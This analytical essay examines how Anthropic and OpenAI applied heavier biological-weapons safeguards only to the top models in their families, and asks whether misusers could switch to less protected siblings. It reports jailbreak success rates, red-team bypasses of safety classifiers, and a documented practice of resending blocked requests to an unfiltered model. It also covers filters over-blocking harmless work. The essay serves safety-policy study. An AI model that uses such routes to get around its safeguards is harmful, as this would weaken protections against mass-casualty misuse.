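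One API restriction may be connected with biology. In *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers complained that they had to verify their organisation's identity before they could stream answers from these two models, which means receiving an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Unverified developers could still get each answer once it was complete.

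These are the two models that OpenAI's biological safeguards covered in the API. The GPT-5 system card had warned that developers who did not provide identity information might face limits on how they could query the models. A limit on streaming would make sense as a safeguard, because without streaming a monitor can check the complete answer before the user sees any of it. But OpenAI may have had other reasons, and the developers in the thread did not know why the limit existed.

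There is no public report that biological safeguards moved either launch date. Altman confirmed in July that GPT-5 was close to release. Android Authority (2025) mentions a later report that it was on track for August, and it came out that month. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards caused no delay, because a company can change an internal date without announcing it.

### Heavier safeguards on every sibling

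Anthropic could have put ASL-3 safeguards on Sonnet 4 as well. Its pre-launch bug bounty had used the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, so the company already had some experience defending a Sonnet-class model this way.

Most of the security measures protected the whole company, so covering Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 would probably not have delayed the launch by much. It might even have saved some time, because Anthropic would only have needed to rule out ASL-4 for Sonnet 4, which was much easier than ruling out ASL-3.

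OpenAI would have had more to do. It already had the filters, but it would have had to either repeat its biological safety training and testing for gpt-5-main or rely on the filters alone.

A safety check would also have had to run without noticeably slowing the fast model. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5 took 72 seconds to produce its first token in the API. Users would hardly notice another second or two after that wait, but they would notice it with a model that normally answers at once.

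For both companies, the larger cost of filtering every sibling would have come after the launch, from running the filters on far more traffic. Suppose filters add a fraction c to the computing needed for the traffic they cover, and the upper tier accounts for a fraction s of the developer's computing. Filtering only the upper tier then increases total computing by s × c, while filtering every sibling increases it by c, so confining the filters to the upper tier saves (1 − s) × c.

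**The figures in this example are invented.** A developer's upper tier uses 15% of its computing, and the table shows how much the filters add to the total.

| Models covered | Filters that add 20% | Filters that add 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier only | 3% | 0.15% |
| Whole family | 20% | 1% |

The split saves 17 percentage points with the expensive filters, which could determine whether a free product is affordable, but less than one point with the cheap ones. Judging from the research version, Anthropic's launch classifiers were probably closer to the expensive kind.

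The calculation assumes that c is the same for every sibling, which was probably not true of the Claude models. Sonnet 4's price is a fifth of Opus 4's. If prices roughly follow computing costs, a separate classifier that adds 5% to the cost of Opus 4 would add 25% to the cost of Sonnet 4. The split would then have saved Anthropic more than the formula gives.

OpenAI charged developers the same price per token for its fast and thinking models, but the thinking model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Checking a final answer of the same length would therefore have made up a larger share of the fast model's total cost.

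The best figures on use of the thinking model come from Altman. Three days after the launch, he said that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

These figures are shares of users, while s is a share of computing. A free user who got one thinking answer counted as a reasoning user for that day, even if the fast model answered everything else. The thinking model's share of free users' messages was therefore probably below 7%. Its share of computing could have been much higher, because each thinking answer uses more computing.

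The share of messages is the better guide to the cost of a monitor that mainly reads messages and final answers. If thinking answers made up 7% of free users' messages, OpenAI would have had to check about 14 times as many messages from free users to cover the fast model too. ChatGPT had nearly 700 million weekly users at the time, so this would have added a large expense, even with a cheap first-stage classifier.

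Altman's figures also show that the share of traffic under the heavier safeguards grew with the GPT-5 launch. The router brought reasoning to many people who had never chosen a reasoning model from the menu. Most everyday questions still fell outside the heavier safeguards.

Anthropic's launch documents give no comparable figure for Sonnet 4's share of Claude traffic, but it was probably large. Sonnet 4 served all the free users, and it cost developers one-fifth as much per token as Opus 4. It also scored about the same as Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems (72.7% versus 72.5%). GitHub planned to use Sonnet 4 to power the new coding agent in Copilot.

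The evidence suggests that Anthropic, at least, could have applied the stricter safeguards to its whole model family on roughly the same schedule, but at a considerably higher running cost. In this comparison, splitting the family protected the lower tier's price and speed more than the launch date.

### Holding back only the top model

A developer whose heavier safeguards are late can still release the sibling models that don't need them. If Opus 4's safeguards had been delayed, Anthropic could have launched Sonnet 4 in May and Opus 4 later. Sonnet 4 would have been a respectable launch by itself, given its coding score and its availability on the free plan. With extended thinking off for both models, it also scored 70.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, close to Opus 4's 74.9%.

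Without Opus 4, Anthropic would have lost its most expensive model and the main new attraction of its paid plans. It had promoted Opus 4 as able to work on a task for several hours, and far better at this than any Sonnet model. Customers who wanted a model that could do this would have had to wait or buy from a competitor.

Holding back the thinking model would have hurt OpenAI more. In *Gpt-5, gpt-5-mini, and gpt-5-nano now available in the API*, OpenAI promoted GPT-5 to developers as its strongest coding model, and in the API that name meant the thinking model. Without it, OpenAI would have launched a successor to the chat model GPT-4o and had to keep o3 for harder questions, because the router would have had no new thinking model to send them to.

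A company can also hold a model back from the public while giving it to selected customers. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Google describes its releases to trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations as "low-risk" and restricted, and its safety framework does not count them as public deployments. A restricted release would have let Anthropic or OpenAI learn from real use of the top model, but it would have brought in little revenue and left most paying users without the model.

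Splitting the family let each company delay one model without delaying the others, though neither had to in 2025. If the filters had failed a late test, Anthropic could have postponed Opus 4 and kept its date for Sonnet 4. A developer that treats the whole family as one model would have to hold back every sibling until the safeguards were fixed. Being able to delay one model alone also makes it less risky to announce a launch date, even if the developer never has to do it.

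### Delaying the whole family

The length of a general delay would have depended on how much safeguard work remained. If OpenAI had begun only when it finished GPT-5, the delay could have been very long, since its biological safeguards built on more than a year of work. Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model after it released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, about three months before the Claude 4 launch. But some of its work had started much earlier. Anthropic had discussed two-person approval for access to model weights in July 2023, and outside auditors had already reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 security controls.

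Delaying all the models would have had the largest commercial cost and the smallest safety benefit. Users would have had to wait for Sonnet 4 and gpt-5-main, which the companies considered safe enough to release without the heavier safeguards. Waiting would not have protected Opus 4's weights from theft, because a thief can steal an unreleased model. Delay would have made sense mainly if the companies had doubted their assessment of the lower-tier models and wanted more time to test them.

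### Did early preparation keep the dates?

Preparing safeguards in advance explains the launch of Opus 4, the upper tier, better than splitting the family does. Anthropic needed working ASL-3 safeguards before it could sell Opus 4 on 22 May, however many sibling models it left at ASL-2. Without that preparation, the split would have kept only Sonnet 4 on schedule.

Anthropic's early start therefore reduced the risk from a model near the threshold and removed a possible cause of delay.

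OpenAI saved time by reusing ChatGPT agent's filters. But GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High and offered through the API, so the company needed new ways to tell a malicious developer from an innocent developer with a malicious customer.

OpenAI's safeguards still had known weaknesses before the launch. The company was patching the jailbreak found by the UK AI Security Institute. The research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the system and found several partial vulnerabilities, along with a possible way past all of the monitoring, although the answers obtained this way were much worse. OpenAI was working on some of these problems and planned to strengthen the system after the launch. It judged the remaining risk low enough to go ahead.

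When Anthropic launched, its limits on data leaving its secure systems were also still "preliminary", and it had yet to reduce the number of exceptions to its security controls. The ASL-3 security standard had anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic's share was 5.2%, near the bottom of that range, even with related roles included.

After the launch, FAR.AI reported that it got past Opus 4's input classifier with a simple, reusable trick and had little trouble with the output classifier. Anthropic had warned that the first version of its safeguards would almost certainly be imperfect, and it planned to find and repair such gaps. But the result suggests that the launch date depended partly on how much imperfection Anthropic would accept, as well as on how early it had started.

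The split may have made it easier to prepare for launch. A company that applies the safeguards only to its upper tier needs fewer computers for filtering and fewer people to review suspicious accounts on the first day. If either had been scarce, protecting every model could have delayed the launch even though the filters worked. Neither company has published enough about its capacity to show whether it had such a shortage.

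The upper-tier models could not have launched when they did without early preparation, but it is unclear whether any launch date depended on the split. The split more clearly helped the product range, because it let both companies offer a widely used model without running the heavier filters on it.

### Did Anthropic loosen its own commitments?

A company can also keep a launch date by loosening its own requirements. Critics accused Anthropic of doing this in two ways around the launch of Opus 4.

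The first accusation, which a critic made on launch day, was that Anthropic was releasing a model under ASL-3 while its policy still did not explain what ASL-4 safeguards would involve. The policy contained only a plan to add more information later. In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

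An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and that it had tested Opus 4 against the weapons threshold. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

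Anthropic's reply answers part of the accusation. The company had a threshold for ASL-4 and checked that Opus 4 was below it, which mattered most for the safety of this release. But the 2023 promise also required Anthropic to write detailed warning-sign tests in advance. Anthropic had disclosed its decision not to keep that promise, but the main list of changes on its website did not highlight the decision, and readers had to find it in a linked document.

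Anthropic is unlikely to have dropped this promise to save the May launch date if the change dates from October 2024, as the spokesperson indicated. Dropping it did make the launch easier, though, because the original wording would have required Anthropic to finish the ASL-4 tests before training Opus 4. Sonnet 4, as an ASL-2 model, would not have faced that condition, so the split would have protected it but not Opus 4.

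The second accusation, about the 14 May amendment, is harder to dismiss because of its timing. After the amendment, ASL-3 security no longer had to guard against "sophisticated" insiders, a group that included any employee with permanent access to the systems that process model weights or the ability to request temporary access.

Anthropic treated its change to the requirement as minor. Critics objected that many employees might be able to request access, and that the timing made it look as though Anthropic would otherwise have missed the standard or found it too expensive. There is no public evidence that this was the reason. But when a company changes a requirement so soon before it applies, outsiders have little reason to treat the original as a firm commitment.

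Opus 4's weights needed protection from the moment they existed, whether or not Anthropic sold the model, so neither splitting the family nor launching later would have solved this problem. If the old standard was too hard to meet by May, Anthropic could have kept that standard only by improving its security sooner or by not having the model.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google made a similar decision on 1 August 2025, six days before the GPT-5 launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an enhanced reasoning model in the Gemini 2.5 family that works on several hypotheses at once. Google tested Deep Think in full because it was exceptionally different from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models the company had already assessed.

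Google defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without suitable protections. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

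Deep Think reached the alert threshold, but Google had not concluded that the model was at the critical level. Google said it needed more evaluation to decide, and added protections as a precaution, including measures to stop dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse and action against abusive accounts. When The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* describes the model as crossing "a critical threshold", it is referring to the alert threshold.

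Google released Deep Think to the public with these protections in place. The Decoder reports that Google gave a stronger version, which performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, only to a group of mathematicians and researchers. Google did not attribute this restriction to biological risk. The stronger version needed hours to solve its problems, so the cost of running it is enough to explain the restriction.

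Security was less of an obstacle to this launch than it was for Anthropic. Google's protections for model weights already met the standard its framework required at the first critical level, so it did not need a new security programme for Deep Think. As in the earlier cases, Google released a borderline model because it had protections ready, and it added them to a particular model within a family.

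In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that was reaching a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations. She said Google's evaluations had not yet found a model at that point.

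## Could a misuser simply turn to the less protected sibling?

Leaving one model without the heavier filters kept it cheap and quick for ordinary users. The most obvious objection to splitting a model family this way is that a misuser can ask Sonnet 4 a question that Opus 4 blocks.

A misuser can choose whichever model gives more help, the upper-tier model with its safeguards or the lower-tier model. Better safeguards on the upper-tier model reduce only the help that model gives. Once that help has fallen to the lower-tier model's level, improving the safeguards further does nothing to stop a misuser who is willing to switch.

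Protecting the stronger model still helps, because it limits a misuser to the help the weaker model gives. But the developer has to be right that the stronger model would give much more help, and that the weaker one gives little enough to stay on sale. Anthropic's policy addresses the second point by allowing ASL-2 only for models sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. A misuser who switches to Sonnet 4 therefore gets only help that the policy accepts, provided Anthropic assessed that model correctly. If it didn't, the filters on Opus 4 don't limit the help that Sonnet 4 gives.

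The formula also assumes that people use one model at a time. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that attackers could combine several models to pool their abilities or get around individual safeguards. The combination could then be more useful than any of the models alone.

### An illustration from the Claude 4 trial

Anthropic's acquisition trial, in which small groups wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon, provides numbers for the formula. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, so Sonnet 4 added 17 percentage points and Opus 4 added 38. If safeguards remove a fraction r of Opus 4's help, the two models are equally useful when (1 − r) × 38 = 17, or r is about 0.55. Above that level, Sonnet 4 is more useful to a misuser.

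Opus 4's safeguards were probably already past that point. In Anthropic's separate test of a jailbreak, people using a model with safeguards did no better than people using only the internet, although each group had only eight members. If the safeguards removed 90% of Opus 4's help, 3.8 points would remain, while Sonnet 4 would offer 17. On these figures, even perfect safeguards on Opus 4 alone could reduce the best available help only from 38 points to 17.

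The crossover point depends heavily on Sonnet 4's score, which is uncertain. The table keeps the other two averages fixed and changes only what Sonnet 4 adds.

| Assumption about Sonnet 4 | Points it adds | Share of Opus 4's help that safeguards must remove before Sonnet 4 is better |
|---|---|---|
| Published average, 42% | 17 | 55% |
| Released version raises the average by 5 points | 22 | 42% |
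| Top of the published range, 53% | 28 | 26% |
| Bottom of the published range, 31% | 6 | 84% |
| Refusals remove half of its help | 8.5 | 78% |

The second row matters because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that was probably weaker than the released model. The last row matters because participants used models without safeguards, whereas the Sonnet 4 that Anthropic sold had refusal training that a misuser would first have had to get past. The figure of "half" is invented, because Anthropic did not estimate how much help the refusals would deny a persistent user.

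A larger problem is that scores on written plans don't measure the probability of causing harm. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic describes making a weapon as prone to failure and often limited by one or more bottleneck steps. In such a process, a moderate difference in skill can greatly change the chance of success.

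Suppose a project has ten steps, that failing any of them ends it, and that a group's average score is its chance of getting each step right. The Opus 4 group would then succeed 0.63¹⁰ of the time, or about 1%, and the Sonnet 4 group 0.42¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.017%. The Opus 4 group would be nearly 60 times as likely to succeed, so safeguards would have to cut its chance of success by about 98% before Sonnet 4 became the better source of help.

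In real projects, people can retry a failed step, so a single failure matters less than it does in this example. But the example shows that the 55% figure depends on treating every point on the rubric as equally valuable. The more steps an attacker has to get right, the stronger the case for giving sibling models different safeguards.

### Moving between the GPT-5 models

The same calculation is impossible for GPT-5 because OpenAI published neither an uplift trial nor biological test scores for gpt-5-main. However, OpenAI's launch documents show how easily a user could move between the tiers.

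In ChatGPT, the router sends harder problems to the thinking model, so a difficult question about a failed experiment is more likely to reach the model with the biological filters. This is a useful side effect of a router that OpenAI designed to improve answers. The router is not a security barrier, because users can influence it by how they phrase a request, and developers can avoid it by calling the fast model directly.

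The router moves users between safeguard tiers, but reaching a usage limit should not. When users reach a limit, gpt-5-thinking-mini replaces gpt-5-thinking and has the same biological safeguards. Gpt-5-main-mini replaces gpt-5-main, and OpenAI lists neither under those safeguards.

Journalists later tested some of the smaller models. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports that a jailbreak worked in 49% of tests on GPT-5-mini, 93% on o4-mini and 97.2% on OpenAI's two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the same tests, the flagship GPT-5 refused all 20 times.

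Twenty refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, which is still far below 49%, so the smaller sibling was clearly easier to jailbreak by this method. It is less clear whether that sibling was in the lower safeguard tier, because "GPT-5-mini" could mean either of two models. It is OpenAI's API name for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but NBC News describes it as the model that takes over in ChatGPT when users reach their limits, which could also be gpt-5-main-mini.

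If NBC News tested gpt-5-main-mini, a free user could have reached much weaker protections just by sending enough messages. If it tested gpt-5-thinking-mini, the heavier safeguards failed in some cases. Even then, the biological filters may not have failed, because the questions also covered explosives, chemical agents and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's first filter screens only for biology.

A jailbreak that works does not always produce useful answers. For NBC News, Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers about biological weapons from the larger open-weight model. Many individual steps appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together as a full set of instructions.

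There is also some evidence of real attempts at misuse. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) adds that OpenAI told the Journal most of the questions were about poisons.

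Neither summary identifies which model gave the answers. That detail would help show whether the split mattered, since the fast model answered most questions in ChatGPT. A user who never thought about model tiers could have received an answer from the lower-tier model by default.

### Do models of this class help novices at all?

If the models give novices little practical help, it matters much less that misusers can switch between them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of this so far, a laboratory trial that ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 people had only the internet.

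Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks, which used harmless materials and together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The trial detected no improvement from the models, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, they estimated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

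Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language model group also got further through most of the procedures. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

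The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task.

Participants could use both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with safety classifiers off, and GPT-5 once OpenAI released it on 7 August. The results are evidence that even unfiltered access to the upper tier gave novices limited help with physical laboratory work. They are more reassuring about Sonnet 4, because participants could switch to a stronger model whenever they liked and would probably have done no better with Sonnet 4 alone.

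However, Hong and colleagues did not report results for each model, so they did not measure the gap between siblings. Their trial tested laboratory work but left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and much of the planning, which Anthropic's trial tested without any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found much larger benefits on tasks done at a computer. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models got about 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The headline figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and the percentage correct was about three and a half times as high.

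On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% and those without them 5.1%, while expert virologists averaged 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores. Models generally helped novices, except on a long virology design task, where novices with and without them did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of the models' advantage.

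This study is relevant to the substitution objection because participants could switch freely between models. Only 11% used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study, and its release had no significant effect on the results. Most of the benefit therefore came from models outside ASL-3, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study did not test Sonnet 4 or gpt-5-main separately, but it suggests that novices did not need Opus 4 to get substantial help with written biology problems.

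Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safeguards did little to stop participants. They wrote in their paper's summary that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. In their fuller account, they wrote that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. This is weaker evidence, because the 89.6% would include anyone who never met a refusal, or who met one and didn't mention it. Many of the questions also came from academic tests, which models rarely refuse to answer.

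Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, have reached different conclusions over time. A 2024 study found that language models of that period did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. In June 2025, three weeks after the Claude 4 launch, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They wanted better tests, but thought broader measures might still be needed to prevent a catastrophe.

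If Brent and McKelvey are right, Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds for stronger safeguards too high. Sonnet 4 and probably gpt-5-main would have needed those safeguards, and so would some older models. The laboratory trial suggests instead that even the upper tier may have been below the danger threshold. The trial deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether novices can do the physical work, because it measured what people did. But it is too small to show that the help was harmless, and it does not show what more skilled attackers would gain.

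### The case for leaving the sibling unfiltered

Defenders of the split can argue that a misuser who could not use Sonnet 4 would turn to something else. On this argument, the risk that matters is Sonnet 4's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from other available tools. In Anthropic's trial, Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had an uplift of 1.53 times. With the same control score of 25%, that would be a gain of about 13 percentage points, compared with 17 for Sonnet 4. Filtering Sonnet 4 while leaving Sonnet 3.7 unfiltered would therefore have reduced the best available help by only about four points.

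The argument is probably stronger for gpt-5-main. SecureBio found that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had about as much biological knowledge as gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI had released its open-weight models two days before GPT-5. A determined misuser had little reason to choose gpt-5-main, a fast chat model, over a downloadable reasoning model, which no company can monitor or withdraw.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to examples of dangerous answers by saying the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The companies also acknowledged continuing risks. Pearl similarly argues that reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now.

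But the marginal-risk argument is a weak defence of the split in particular, because it also applies to the upper tier. If o3 was as capable as gpt-5-thinking, filtering gpt-5-thinking added little protection while o3 had only its older safeguards. A developer that accepts the argument for one sibling needs to explain why it doesn't apply to the other. And if every company points to its competitors' weaker safeguards, none of them has a reason to strengthen its own first. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety measures, told NBC News that an equally powerful model without such guardrails would inevitably appear, and that regulation was necessary because voluntary measures were not enough.

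A better argument for the split is that the strongest model has no substitute. If Opus 4 could guide a novice through a step that no earlier model could, filtering it removed help that was unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic's red-teamers gave this some support when they described Opus 4 as qualitatively different from earlier models.

Switching to a weaker model may also hinder a novice more than an expert, who can correct the model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, or to know what to ask next. A novice may therefore waste weeks on those mistakes. The CBRN-3 and High thresholds both concern people without expertise, so a moderate gap in accuracy between the models could protect more than the average scores suggest.

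A misuser who tries the upper-tier model first also risks being caught. OpenAI can ban users whose conversations with the thinking model look dangerous, and a full account ban would presumably remove their access to the fast model too. The risk of a ban on the upper tier doesn't stop someone who starts with the lower tier, as free Claude users had to.

The remaining argument is that wrongly blocking a harmless question annoys a legitimate biologist as much on Sonnet 4 as on Opus 4, but a filter prevents less harm on Sonnet 4 if that model is less capable. To use invented rates, if one biology conversation in 10,000 comes from a misuser and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, it would block about 100 harmless conversations for every conversation with a misuser. When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter mostly affects innocent people.

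OpenAI accepted this drawback for gpt-5-thinking, and thought its policy was more likely to cause too many refusals than too few. But The Decoder reports that executives told staff the models should not refuse so often that they blocked health researchers.

An unfiltered sibling gives those researchers an alternative. If Opus 4 blocks a virologist's question, the virologist can ask Sonnet 4 and perhaps get a slightly worse answer. But a misuser can do the same, and the developer can't allow it for the virologist and prevent it for the misuser unless it knows who they are.

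The obvious solution is to filter every sibling and switch off some of the blocking for vetted users, which either company could have done. Students and small laboratories would benefit less from this than a vaccine company, because they may find it harder to pass the vetting and are more likely to rely on the cheaper model.

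## Did the split last?

The split between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lasted about four months. Anthropic gave the next Sonnet model ASL-3 safeguards in September 2025, and by October 2026 it was putting biological filters on even its smallest new model. OpenAI first treated one of its fast models as High in May 2026. Sibling models still did not all have the same protection after these changes, because Anthropic had by then introduced a new distinction among models that all have filters.

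### Sonnet 4.5 moves up to ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, 130 days after Sonnet 4. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model was not "notably more capable" under the company's policy, so the policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic had prepared for ASL-3 anyway because it expected Sonnet 4.5 to compare well with Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4.

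Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Sonnet 4.5. It ran no uplift trial or expert red-teaming, although these had provided much of its case for giving Opus 4 stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4. It instead checked whether Sonnet 4.5 scored like the Opus models that already had ASL-3 safeguards.

The table also includes Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October. The scores for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 come from the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*.

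| Test | Sonnet 4 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Best earlier Opus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.85 (Opus 4.1) |
| Long-form virology task 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.75 (Opus 4) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36% | 32% | 39.7% | 42.9% (Opus 4.1) |
| Safeguard level | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |

Sonnet 4's virology scores had been 0.55 and 0.635 in May, so one rose by about 0.05 and the other fell by about as much. Anthropic did not explain the changes, but they suggest that small differences in scores on these tasks mean little.

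The gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 is much larger, at about 0.3 on each task. Sonnet 4.5 scored above the 0.80 rule-in line on both tasks, while Opus 4 did so on only one. On the other tests, Sonnet 4.5 was roughly level with the Opus models. It did slightly worse on the Virology Capabilities Test, matched or beat the human baseline on three of the four LAB-Bench tasks, and still could not design DNA orders that both worked and escaped screening.

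As with Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, though it did not claim that the model had. It again called its decision to add protection precautionary and provisional, and automated tests were enough to justify that decision.

The change also weakens the argument that filters were too expensive for a mid-priced model. Anthropic charged developers the same for the filtered model as for the unfiltered Sonnet 4, released four months earlier, according to its launch post, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Anthropic may have accepted a lower profit on each answer, or the filters may have become cheaper since May.

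### Sonnet 4 becomes the fallback

Sonnet 4 then became a fallback for Sonnet 4.5. When the filters interrupted a conversation with Sonnet 4.5, the user could continue it with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic described as posing a lower CBRN risk. This made the filters' mistakes less disruptive.

Anthropic reported that it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since it released Opus 4, which implies a fivefold cut before the Opus 4 launch. Anthropic gave no underlying rates, so we can't tell from these figures how many harmless conversations the filters still blocked.

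Some of those conversations probably had nothing to do with biology. Anthropic warned in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for Claude app users, that encoded text, long and complicated instructions, and git commit hashes could trigger the filters. A commit hash is the string of letters and digits that identifies a saved version of a program. Programmers use them every day, and Anthropic was promoting Sonnet 4.5 as the best coding model in the world. Sonnet 4 was a reasonable substitute for a programmer whose work the filter had mistaken for a disguised request.

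Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised developers to automate the switch by writing software that detects a blocked request, resends it to Sonnet 4 and logs the incident.

This advice officially recommended what critics of the split had feared. A program that retries every blocked request on Sonnet 4 can't distinguish mistaken blocks from correct ones, so it resends both.

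The arrangement is consistent with Anthropic's view that Sonnet 4 was too weak to need ASL-3. It gave misusers no new ability, since Sonnet 4 was already on sale. But it made the assessment of Sonnet 4 more important, because in September Anthropic directed users to that model, while in May they had to think of trying it themselves.

Anthropic had other ways to help legitimate users, including exemptions for vetted researchers. Switching to a less protected model was quicker because it required no application, but it worked only while such a model was available. Anthropic has since retired both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

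### Haiku 4.5 stays at ASL-2

The split continued in October 2025, when Anthropic's newest Sonnet had heavier safeguards than Haiku 4.5, the newest of its smallest models. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says the company released the model under ASL-2 because it posed only limited CBRN risks.

Anthropic again used only automated tests, this time to rule out ASL-3. It also skipped the pre-release testing by government partners that earlier models had gone through, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model.

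On the first virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, well above Sonnet 4 and near the top of the middle zone that calls for further evaluation. Anthropic argued that the model's skill was unreliable because it scored only 0.17 on the second task.

The published subscores show where the difference came from. The reported totals match the product of the scores for sequence design and laboratory protocols.

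| Model and task | Sequence design | Laboratory protocols | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, task 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Sonnet 4, task 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Opus 4.1, task 1 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Haiku 4.5, task 2 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 4, task 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The models' protocol scores are almost identical, and the smallest model scores highest on each task. The models differ almost entirely in sequence design. These tasks therefore provide little evidence that a smaller model is worse at explaining laboratory work, which is where a novice might need the most help.

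Anthropic based its conclusion on the results as a whole. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of the five ASL-3 tests, and below it on every ASL-4 test. That makes it a better candidate for ASL-2 than Sonnet 4 had been. But Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4 partly because it resembled Sonnet 3.7, and then used Sonnet 4 as a reference point for Haiku 4.5. If the judgement about Sonnet 4 was wrong, some of that error carried over into the judgement about Haiku 4.5.

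### OpenAI's fast models

OpenAI took longer to move its lower tier to the High designation in biology. GPT-5.5 Instant, the first fast model it treated as High, came about nine months after the GPT-5 launch. Earlier fast models, including GPT-5.1 Instant, were therefore outside the designation, despite OpenAI's looser wording about GPT-5.1.

The tests alone don't explain the timing, since GPT-5.5 Instant still scored below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. The case for treating it as High seems to have been no clearer than the case for gpt-5-thinking.

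The change was probably larger for OpenAI than the move to Sonnet 4.5 was for Anthropic. If the fast model still answered most ChatGPT questions in May 2026, OpenAI's High safeguards went from covering a small part of free users' traffic to covering most of it. OpenAI was evidently now willing to pay to check all those messages.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the 2026 policy

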